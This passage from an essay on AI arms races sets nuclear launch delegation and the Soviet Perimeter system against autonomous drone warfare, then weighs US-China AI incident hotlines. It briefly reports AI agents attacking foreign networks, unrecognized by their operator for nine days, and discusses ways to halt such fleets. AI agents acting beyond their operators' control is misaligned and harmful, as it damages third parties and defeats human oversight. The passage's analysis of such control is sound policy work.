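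Neither country gave up much by agreeing. A president makes this decision rarely, if ever, so automating it would save no wages, and submarines that can survive a first strike reduce the need to answer within minutes. A mistake could destroy the country that made it. In the two-firm game's terms, each side bears an enormous share of the harm from a mistake and gains little from delegating, so each would keep people in charge whatever the other did. That also explains why the two leaders did not need verification.

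Even here, fear of losing the chance to respond has created pressure to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If the system's sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it could give a few officers in a bunker the power to launch. People still held that power, but the system helped determine when they received it.

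Drone warfare has almost none of these advantages. Commanders make such decisions thousands of times, jamming favors the side whose weapons can act alone, and a single mistaken strike rarely threatens the country responsible. Leaders also talk about AI as a contest with one winner. According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The New Indian Express describes a model of such races from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a bigger prize for the winner means fewer possible agreements that both sides would rationally keep.

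When Trump hosted Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei calls a hotline. A hotline needs little verification, because a government whose agents have attacked a foreign network by accident wants the other side to believe that it was an accident. But it doesn't determine who may stop those agents, and it is useful only once a government knows that the agents are its own. OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents. Each government could also promise to halt any fleet of agents that the other credibly reports, and to investigate before restarting it. Each could then judge the other's compliance by whether the attack on its own networks stopped, without inspecting the other's software.
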